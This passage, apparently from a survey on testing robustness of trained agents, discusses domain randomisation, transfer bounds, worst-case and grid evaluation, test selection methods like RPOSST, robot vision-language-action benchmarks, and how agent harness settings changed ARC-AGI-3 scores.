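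| Half-cheetah | 2,167 ± 411 | 3,048 ± 653 | 3,093 ± 649 |
| Ant | 1,307 ± 250 | 1,733 ± 345 | 1,793 ± 299 |

ADP's gain over uniform randomisation was 19% for the hopper and 24% for the walker, but under 4% for the other two. These figures are also averages, and a higher average over a wide range doesn't show that the worst environment improved.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the continuity hypothesis. The most relevant one varied the bin width on the walker's left-foot friction. Bins of 0.1 led to worse policies, while bins of 0.001 did no harm. Xu and colleagues see this as support, but using narrower bins assumes less continuity. They had expected overly narrow bins to make policies worse, presumably because training would rarely return to the same bin. Since 400 bins worked as well as 40, pooling results from neighbouring settings may not have mattered much.

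The test curves don't settle the question either. Neighbouring test values are 0.2 apart, which is 20 times the bin width, and each curve averages policies from five training runs, so a jump in one policy's score might not be visible. But some parameters, such as the half-cheetah's shin mass, hardly affected the score at the tested values, so L may be small for them. A direct test of the hypothesis would measure J for one trained policy at many closely spaced values, with enough rollouts at each to separate jumps from noise.

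### Widening the range automatically

With a fixed range, the designer has to guess how wide it should be. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single environment and widens the range as the policy improves:

1. Draw all parameters from their current ranges, then pick one parameter at random and set it to its lower or upper limit.
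2. Run the policy there and store the score with that limit.
3. Once the limit has enough scores, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outward. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.

Between these tests, ordinary training continues on random draws from the current ranges.

The researchers compared automatic ranges with hand-chosen ones on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target orientations. Each trial was capped at 50 successes. After about 14 days of training each, both policies did well in simulation, averaging 42.5 successes with the hand-chosen ranges and 40.5 with the automatic ones. Over ten trials on the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 respectively. The simulated test environments came from hand-chosen ranges, and a high average over them was a poor guide to performance on the real hand. A policy that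 trained for longer and reached wider automatic ranges averaged 32 successes on the real hand. With the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two of ten trials.

The widening rule tests only the limits. Good scores there imply good scores inside only if the task gets harder towards the limits. If J has a single peak as wind varies, so that it never rises again after it starts to fall, then J at any wind strength between the limits is at least the lower of the two limit scores.

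Continuity is not enough for this. If the lander scores 0.9 at wind strengths of 0.2 and 0.8, its score at 0.5 could be as low as 0.6 with L = 1, or 0 with L = 4. The earlier policy that crashes only when gusts match the rhythm of its corrections has this kind of weakness. The upper limit may have come close to 0.5 as it moved outward, but it moves in steps and could have skipped a narrow dip in the score. Even if the policy passed there then, the policy has changed since.

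Averaging the scores at a limit can also hide a failure in a corner. With gravity fixed at its maximum and wind drawn at random, policy A averages 0.776, so a threshold of 0.75 would allow the range to grow even though the policy always fails in that corner. With eight parameters, a policy that fails whenever all of them are in the upper half of their ranges would average 0.992 at each upper limit.

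### When does randomised training transfer?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, give conditions under which good average performance implies good performance in a single environment. They assume that the real system matches one of the simulator's environments, though nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the best average performance. They then bound how far this policy falls short of the best policy for the real system.

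Suppose some policy, in every environment, comes within C of the best achievable score there. The randomised policy has at least as high an average, so its average shortfall is at most C. No shortfall is negative. In any region that training draws with probability ν, the average shortfall is therefore at most C/ν, and at least one environment in the region is no worse than that. If the region is a ball of radius ε around the real system, continuity then extends the result to the real system and gives a bound of

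C/ν + L·ε.

Chen and colleagues assume continuity only for the randomised policy's own score. The argument also requires the best achievable score to change gradually. Otherwise, a large reward could be available only in the real system, and randomised training would not reward the policy for learning to collect it. If both scores have the same Lipschitz constant L, the second term becomes 2L·ε.

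For the lander, let C = 0.001 and L = 1, and put the real system in the middle of the square. A uniform draw lands within ε of it with probability 4ε². The bound on the shortfall is tightest, at about 0.19, when ε is about 0.063. With eight parameters, the tightest bound is about 0.66. This guarantee also weakens as parameters are added, because fewer training environments are close to the real one.

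The policy needs memory to make C small. With a record of how the craft has responded so far, it can estimate roughly which environment it is in and act accordingly. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of clearly different environments, the total shortfall grows only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon H. If some environments are nearly identical, the bound grows with √H, apart from logarithmic terms, and they show that no policy can do better than √H in general. Both bounds grow more slowly than H, so the shortfall per step goes to 0 as H increases, even though the total reward can grow in proportion to H.

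The robot hand did use its memory in this way. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down again before recovering.

However, the theory does not cover the lander, because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps, and a crashed craft can't take off again. Without this condition, Chen and colleagues construct a case where the loss grows in proportion to H, so it never becomes negligible.

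The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all bounds of this kind known to its authors require a finite set of actions, which rules out a motor with continuously adjustable force. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) shows how to efficiently compute a controller with the lowest average cost. In such problems, an unstable system has infinite cost if episodes never end and nothing is discounted. A finite average cost then implies that the controller stabilises all systems except a set with probability 0. An average of scores between 0 and 1 does not guarantee this, because it is always finite.

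### Fitting the range to real data

If training drew more environments close to the real system, ν would increase and the bound would improve. Offline domain randomisation tries to achieve this by fitting a distribution over the simulator's parameters to recorded transitions (state, action, next state) from the real system, then training on draws from that distribution.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that a fitted normal distribution narrows to the true parameters as the data grows. They choose its mean and spread to maximise the likelihood of the recorded transitions. The proof requires that:

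- the simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with its parameters,
- the search for the mean and spread is restricted to a closed and bounded set,
- every recorded transition has a likelihood of at least some c > 0 under every distribution in that set,
- only the true parameters reproduce the real transitions.

If the data include no sideways flight, for instance, they may contain no information about wind, in which case the last condition fails. The fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well.

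Under these conditions, a large error becomes less and less likely as data accumulates. A stronger result, that the estimate converges with probability 1, uses a uniform Lipschitz condition: the log-likelihood of any transition differs between two candidate distributions φ and ψ by at most L·‖φ − ψ‖, with the same L for all transitions. The proof covers the set of candidates with finitely many balls of radius ε/L, applies Hoeffding's inequality at their centres, and uses the Lipschitz condition to extend the result to all other candidates. This L limits how much the fit to the data varies between candidate distributions, whereas the L in a test cover limits how much J varies between environments.

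Fickinger and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. If the transition probability is twice continuously differentiable in the simulator's parameters, with first derivatives of size at most G₁ and second derivatives of size at most G₂, then

L = (G₁ + G₂/2)/c.

With G₁ = 1, G₂ = 2 and c = 0.01, L is 200. They argue that smooth physics usually meets the condition, even with hard contacts, because a slight change in mass or friction changes the transition probabilities only slightly. That is plausible for a noisy simulator, but in a deterministic one a slight change in gravity moves all the probability from one next state to another, so the condition fails for the same reason as the simulation lemma.

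With enough data, more than half of the fitted distribution lies within any chosen distance of the true parameters. In the example with C = 0.001, a distance of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022, whether there are two parameters or eight. The theorems do not specify how much data this takes. The improvement applies only to the system that produced the data. As the fitted distribution narrows, the policy trains on an ever smaller part of Θ, and a second robot with different friction may fall outside that part.

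If no setting of the simulator matches the real system, the loss has an extra term. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences) between the next-state probabilities of the real system and those of the fitted simulator. The theorem gives the term as 4H²Δ, although its proof gives 2H²Δ. For scores averaged over H = 1,000 steps, the smaller version becomes 2,000Δ, so keeping it below 0.05 requires Δ to be below 0.000025.

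### Inside the range, outside it, and outside the parameters

A policy can meet new values inside the range used for training or testing, values outside it, or changes in something that is not a parameter. Suppose the lander scores at least 0.9 on a grid that covers wind strengths up to 0.6 with r = 0.05, and L = 1 on the whole square. Then it scores at least 0.85 at any wind strength up to 0.6. At 0.8, the nearest test is 0.25 away, so the guaranteed score drops to 0.65. This extrapolation is valid only if L also holds beyond 0.6. We can establish that with an argument from the dynamics, but not by estimating a slope from scores inside the range.

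Turbulence is not part of θ in this example because every test held it constant. More tests of gravity and wind would not reveal its effect. The evaluator needs to either separately bound how much turbulence can change the score, or add turbulence as a third parameter and test a larger grid.

Xu and colleagues tested policies against changes of this kind. They trained policies for hoppers and walkers while varying seven physical parameters, then added noise to the measured velocities. Policies trained with ADP tolerated this noise better than those trained with the other methods. With noise in the actions, ADP performed best on the walker. On the hopper, it beat the two worst-case methods and gave more consistent results than uniform randomisation.

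*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tested its policy by putting a rubber glove on the real hand, tying fingers together, covering the hand with a blanket and poking the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several moves under each condition, but the paper did not measure how much its performance dropped. Such results are encouraging, but unlike a score at a known θ, they cannot be extended to other disturbances without a measure of how different two disturbances are.

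### Training for the worst case

Minimax-regret environment design replaces the average with the largest regret (shortfall from the best achievable score) in any environment. A teacher program looks for environments where the student policy's regret is high, and the student trains to reduce it. Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues train a second student and estimate regret as the second student's score minus the first's.

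If a perfect score is possible everywhere on the lander's square, the maximum regret is 1 for policy A and 0.1 for policy B, so this method ranks B above A. If no policy could land in the bad corner, A would have no regret anywhere and would be the best possible policy.

If the teacher and student both optimised perfectly, the student's policy would have the smallest possible maximum regret. Real training does not guarantee this, because the teacher tries only finitely many environments and the second student may fail in the same environments as the first. If neither student can land at a wind strength of 0.5, the estimated regret there is 0, and the teacher gets no reward for choosing that wind strength again.

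## What have robustness tests of trained agents found?

By 2011, researchers commonly evaluated a reinforcement learning algorithm by its average reward in a single benchmark environment. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that this can lead to environment overfitting, in which a designer fits an algorithm so closely to the test environment that it does badly in other environments it was meant for. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The best policy is well known, so a program that contains it and learns nothing would beat every program that learns.

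Whiteson and colleagues propose defining a distribution over environments and drawing new ones for the final test. In the open version of this method, the designer can practise on as many draws as they like but doesn't know which environments the test will contain. The designer can still specialise in the distribution, which is a problem if that distribution is only a guess about real conditions. In the secret version, the designer sees a fixed set of sample environments, and a neutral third party keeps the distribution hidden. This works for a competition, but Whiteson and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep the secret long enough to compare algorithms over several years. They also describe a version that draws a new distribution at random for each trial. For the lander, one trial might use winds between 0 and 0.3 and the next might use winds between 0.5 and 1, so the designer couldn't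 specialise in either range.

Researchers tested evolved pole-balancing controllers on a full grid instead of random draws, using all 729 combinations of six variables at three levels each. Even if the three levels are the centres of equal thirds of each range, the covering radius is 1/6, so with L = 1 the score at an untested point could differ from the score at the nearest test by up to 0.17. Five levels would reduce this to 0.1 but require 15,625 tests.

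### Inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues built a benchmark from six simulated tasks, each with two or three adjustable physical parameters. Every task has three versions. Each parameter stays at its default in the first version (D), varies within a range around the default in the second (R), and falls outside that range in the third (E). For example, the power of the half-cheetah's motors is 0.90 in D, between 0.70 and 1.10 in R, and either between 0.50 and 0.70 or between 1.10 and 1.30 in E.

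They trained policies for 15,000 episodes in each version and tested them for 1,000 episodes in each. An episode counted as a success if the policy reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. "Default" is the success rate for training and testing in D, and "interpolation" is the rate for training and testing in R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the rates for training in D and testing in R, training in D and testing in E, and training in R and testing in E.

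"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared two general-purpose training algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to help policies generalise, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt trains mostly on the worst-scoring tenth of episodes, and RL² gives the policy a memory so it can adapt to its environment.

| Success rate in %, averaged over six tasks | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
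|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

(The first four rows are for a simple network without memory.) Packer and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones, but EPOpt with PPO, a specialised combination, had the best interpolation score. It beat plain PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions and did worse on the other three. The other specialised combinations often failed even in the default environment, so their low scores are mainly evidence that they are hard to train.

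Success rates also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. PPO's success rate on the hopper fell from 86% in the default setting to 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, A2C's success rate was 100% for interpolation and 94% for extrapolation.

How far the scores fall depends partly on the ranges, which Packer and colleagues chose by hand so that a policy trained in D would struggle in R and fail in E. Their tests also leave out most of the parameter space. For the half-cheetah, R covers the middle half of each of three parameter ranges, or one eighth of the space, and E covers the eighth where all three parameters are outside the middle half. Neither version includes the remaining three quarters, where some parameters are ordinary and others extreme.

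### Gradual decline on average

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues compared shifts that stay fixed during an episode with noise that changes at every step. They used five simulated tasks and varied masses, friction, gravity and a steady wind, depending on the task. For each setting they trained 12 policies and ran each one 20 times. The table gives the average returns of PPO policies trained on a two-legged walker without variation. The column headings give the scale of the random changes in testing.

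| What varied in testing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical parameters, fixed within an episode | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |
| Physical parameters, new at every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |

All four declines look gradual, but this is not evidence that J is continuous for any one policy, because each figure averages over many random changes and 12 policies. If each policy walked perfectly up to a different body mass and fell over above it, the average would still decline in small steps. Zhao and colleagues also plotted returns over a grid of fixed shifts, but those plots average over the 12 policies too. To find a jump, an evaluator would have to plot each policy separately.

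Training with noise helped against some kinds of change. When tested with noise of the same scale as in training, policies trained with noisy actions scored 3,044, compared with 2,096 for those trained without noise. Across all five tasks, training with varied physical parameters often improved robustness, including to noise. But walkers trained this way scored 2,985 under fixed shifts of 0.2, compared with 3,229 for those trained without variation.

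Zhao and colleagues also asked whether the policies with the best training scores are the most robust. For every task and type of change, they correlated training return with a combined test score across seven variants of PPO. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, and they conclude that choosing algorithms by training return will often select the least robust one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only three of the correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level (with seven variants, this requires a correlation beyond about ±0.75), and the 20 results are not independent, since they all come from the same variants. Still, the results give no reason to treat a high training score as a sign of robustness. In one training run on the walker, the training and test scores rose together at first, but then the policy began to overfit.

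### Worst-case scores on a grid

Some later work reports worst-case performance instead of averages. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) standardises six simulated control tasks and the sets of environments for training and evaluating policies, so that results from different methods can be compared. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) runs each trained policy on a uniform grid over two or three physical parameters, including friction and the robot's mass, and compares the methods' worst-case scores.

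The lowest score on a grid can be higher or lower than the true worst-case score. It can be too high because the true worst case may lie between grid points, where J can be lower by up to L·r. The 15 × 15 grid described at the start has a covering radius of 1/28 if the values are evenly spaced and include both ends of each range, so with L = 5, J could be about 0.18 lower between grid points. The lowest score can also be too low, because the minimum of many noisy measurements is likely to be one that noise has lowered. Suppose J is 0.8 in all of 100 environments, and each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest measured score will then be about 0.67 on average. Repeating the worst test with new rollouts removes this bias, but it doesn't rule out lower scores between grid points.

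A uniform grid of tests may be least reliable near the worst-case environment. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* proposes a training method that repeatedly searches for the environment in which the current policy does worst. The method struggled on a four-legged robot. The paper conjectures that the worst case has almost no mass or friction, and that this makes the robot's movement rather chaotic and the search very noisy. If so, J may change fastest in the corner of Θ that contains its minimum, where a uniform grid has no more tests than anywhere else.

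*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers disturbances to the agent's observed state, actions and rewards. It warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect how algorithms are evaluated. A claim that one algorithm is more robust than another therefore needs a stated range of disturbances.

### Choosing a few tests from a large pool

Testing every new policy in hundreds of environments is often too slow, especially if the tests involve people. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023), present RPOSST, a method that picks a few test cases from a large pool so that their weighted average score is close to the average over the whole pool. It needs some existing "tuning" policies. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

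1. Run every tuning policy on every test case in the pool and record the results in a table.
2. List the ways in which the pool's test cases might be weighted in the full test, since the designers may later decide that some cases matter more. Combine every tuning policy with every set of weights.
3. Consider every possible group of m test cases, where m is the size of the small test, and start each group with equal weights.
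4. For each group, calculate how far the small test's score is from the full test's score in every combination from step 2. Keep the worst combinations, for instance the worst 1%.
5. Adjust the group's weights to reduce its average error on those worst combinations, then repeat steps 4 and 5.
6. After T rounds, return the group and weights with the lowest such error.

Morrill and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player builds tests and an opponent picks the policies and weights that make those tests least accurate. They prove that after T rounds, the error exceeds the lowest possible with m cases by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. A more general version samples combinations instead of going through all of them, and has a similar guarantee that holds with high probability.

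The small test is guaranteed to be almost as good as any other of its size, but its error may still be large. The guarantee also depends on the tuning policies. Suppose the pool has four cases, and policy A scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 on them, while policy B scores 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, and a test of only the second and fourth cases, weighted equally, gives the same averages. A new policy that scores 0, 1, 0 and 1 also averages 0.5 over the pool, but it averages 1 on the small test. The guarantee extends to new policies only if their results are mixtures of the tuning policies' results, and this policy's are not. Morrill and colleagues therefore recommend using varied tuning policies that come from the same kind of training as the future ones.

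In the most complex experiment with RPOSST, the test cases were one-on-one races against 46 opponents in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. Of these, 43 were trained policies and three were built into the game. Across 100 repetitions with different policies held out, RPOSST chose the same two opponents 90% of the time. One was strong and won about half its races, and the other was weaker and helped identify the worst policies. The three best policies were the same whether judged by these two races or by all 46.

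RPOSST was as accurate as the simpler methods in the comparison, or nearly so, and sometimes clearly more accurate. When the scoring deducted a point for a collision, all methods had larger errors and were about equally accurate. Each tuning policy has to race all 46 opponents first, and each later policy saves 44 races, so RPOSST reduces the total number of races only if there are at least about 5% more new policies than tuning policies.

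RPOSST relies on new policies resembling old ones. Unlike a cover, it doesn't need similar environments to give a policy similar scores, or even a measure of distance between test cases. But it can choose only from the test cases in its pool, so if none of them has strong wind, the chosen tests won't show how a policy performs in it.

We can combine the two approaches. Suppose the pool is the lander's grid of 100 environments, with L = 1 and r = 0.05, and that testing a new policy in five of them estimates its average over the grid to within 0.03. The same five tests estimate its average over the whole square to within 0.03 + Lr = 0.08. They give no such bound on its worst case, because a policy can fail in one of the other 95 environments and still have a good average.

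### Choosing tests that many policies fail

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, select test cases for a different purpose, which is to expose weaknesses that many policies share. Each test case is a starting state together with a fixed random seed, so a given policy always gets the same result. They run a set of strong policies on every candidate case and apply three criteria:

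- Solvability: at least one of the policies must pass. If all of them fail, the case may be impossible.
- Difficulty: the score is the share of policies that fail. With 15 policies, it can be at most 14/15.
- Diversity: they measure how differently the policies behave in the case and how confident they are in their actions. These two measures define a grid of cells, and only the most difficult case in each cell stays in the test set.

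The last step resembles a cover of types of behaviour rather than of Θ. No continuity assumption relates the scores of two cases in the same cell, so a policy that passes one may fail the other.

The method was tested on simplified versions of four Atari games, with a test counted as a failure if the game ended within ten steps. Twenty other policies of similar strength failed more often on the selected cases than on cases that a single policy had failed. The difference was between about 5 and 23 percentage points, depending on the game and on how the candidates were generated. In *Seaquest*, the failure rate rose from 77% to 92%. Using more policies for the selection made the test set harder, but with diminishing returns, and the computation required grew in proportion to the number of policies.

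The solvability criterion kept only the cases that another policy could pass, which were about 40% to 90% of those that a single policy had failed. A better policy might solve some of the rest, so a test set chosen this way can miss the environments with the most room for improvement.

Diversity among the test cases also mattered. In *Asterix*, when the set was just the 2,500 most difficult cases, a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes. With the diversity criterion, the passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. But even a diverse set can't estimate average performance, because Betten and colleagues chose difficult cases. A failure rate of 92% among strong policies reflects that choice, and an ordinary game of *Seaquest* is much easier.

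### Robots with changed cameras, lighting and instructions

Many recent tests concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven things in simulated manipulation tasks: the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. Changes to the viewpoint and the starting state lowered performance most. Models with an extra camera on the robot's wrist were less affected by a new viewpoint, presumably because moving the outside camera leaves the wrist view unchanged.

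Rewording the instructions lowered performance by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested. *LIBERO-Plus* presents evidence that the models rely less on the instruction than one would expect and may work out the task from what they see, so the relatively small drop may not mean that they understand different phrasings. A policy that ignores instructions is unaffected by rewording, but it has no way to select the right task in a scene that allows several.

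An evaluator can test whether a robot that succeeds with a paraphrased instruction understands it or ignores it by corrupting the instruction further. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) uses four conditions: a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words, and no instruction. If a robot still completes the original task without an instruction, its success with paraphrases is not evidence that it understands them.

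Other benchmarks also disturb the robot's actions. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested models under 17 changes to observations, instructions, actions and environments, and found them least robust to changes in their actions. Models that earlier work had made robust to visual changes were no more robust to the other kinds. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) defines 19 changes, of which ten affect the image and three affect the actions, for example by delaying or dropping commands.

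The ranking of weaknesses in such results depends on how large the tested changes are, and a camera angle and a delayed command have no common unit. Doubling the largest camera shift in a benchmark could make camera viewpoint the top-ranked weakness without any change in the models. The results therefore don't establish that actions, or camera viewpoints, are the main weakness of these models. A slope, such as the loss in success rate per degree of rotation, would at least let an evaluator calculate the effect of a different range.

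An average loss for each type of change also can't show whether performance declines gradually. A drop of 25 points could mean that every rewording makes failure a little more likely, or that a quarter of the rewordings always cause failure. The clearest example of a large drop from a small change is the robot that poured ice from a red cup, which rarely succeeded once another red object was in view. Colour is continuous, so testing shades between red and another colour could show whether the drop is abrupt, but there is no such series of steps between two wordings.

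Evidence is mixed on whether environmental factors interact. Their effects were roughly additive in the robot arm experiments with 2,331 trials, but not in the 15 × 15 grid of simulated environments, where changing one parameter at a time would have missed the sharpest drops in performance. However, testing combinations soon requires a large number of tests. The 19 changes in *LIBERO-MOR*, each at a single strength, give 171 pairs and 524,288 possible combinations, including the one with no changes.

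### Language-model agents and discrete conditions

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions step by step. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the prompts, determines what earlier information the model can use, and carries out its actions. Small differences between harnesses can change an agent's score a great deal. For instance, one harness may reject a slightly malformed command that another would repair, which may change everything the agent does afterwards.

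Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that before comparing scores, an evaluator should declare whether the candidate is the model alone or the complete agent, including its harness, and whether the conditions outside the candidate stay fixed or vary over a stated set. Testing a model with several harnesses is a test of robustness if the model is the candidate, but if the complete agent is the candidate, changing the harness creates a new candidate.

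An agent's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number that people need. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

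*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports a newer model's scores on non-public games under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
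|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different levels of effort, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every level. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, which has hardly any room for improvement.

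Comparing scores from different test conditions is misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize considers that harness the fair basis for comparing models from different companies, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. To predict how an agent will perform for users, an evaluator needs to test it with the settings those users will have.

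A covering argument doesn't help predict the score on one harness from the score on the other. In a continuous range, an evaluator can reduce the error by placing tests closer together, but there is nothing between these two harnesses to test. If we set the distance between them to 1, the score at maximum effort has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.36, but we know this only because ARC Prize tested both harnesses, which leaves nothing to predict. OpenAI changed two settings, so an evaluator could also test each change alone, but that would add two more separate conditions, and their scores wouldn't have to lie between the others. An evaluator can, however, change the 175,000-character limit in small steps and see how quickly the score responds.

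Reasoning effort levels have a natural order, but that doesn't justify interpolating between their scores. With the Standard harness, interpolating between no effort and medium effort gives about 37% for low effort, but the actual score was 17.5%. Part of this dip may be noise, because ARC Prize gives a single score for each combination, without a margin of error.

When there are only a few conditions, the evaluator can test all of them without assuming continuity. Zhu and colleagues suggest reporting the result as a range, such as Astra's scores of 17.5% to 99.9% across these 12 combinations. That range doesn't cover a thirteenth combination, and they point out that no finite set of changes can establish robustness to every condition an agent might meet in use. Testing every combination is also expensive. The 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total, and one more setting with two options would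 double the number of runs.

Some discrete conditions, such as the wording of a request, have too many possible values to test them all. Random sampling still works because it requires only a distribution to draw from, not a measure of distance between values. If an evaluator draws 299 requests at random from those that real users have made, and the agent handles all of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the agent would fail on less than 1% of requests from the same source.
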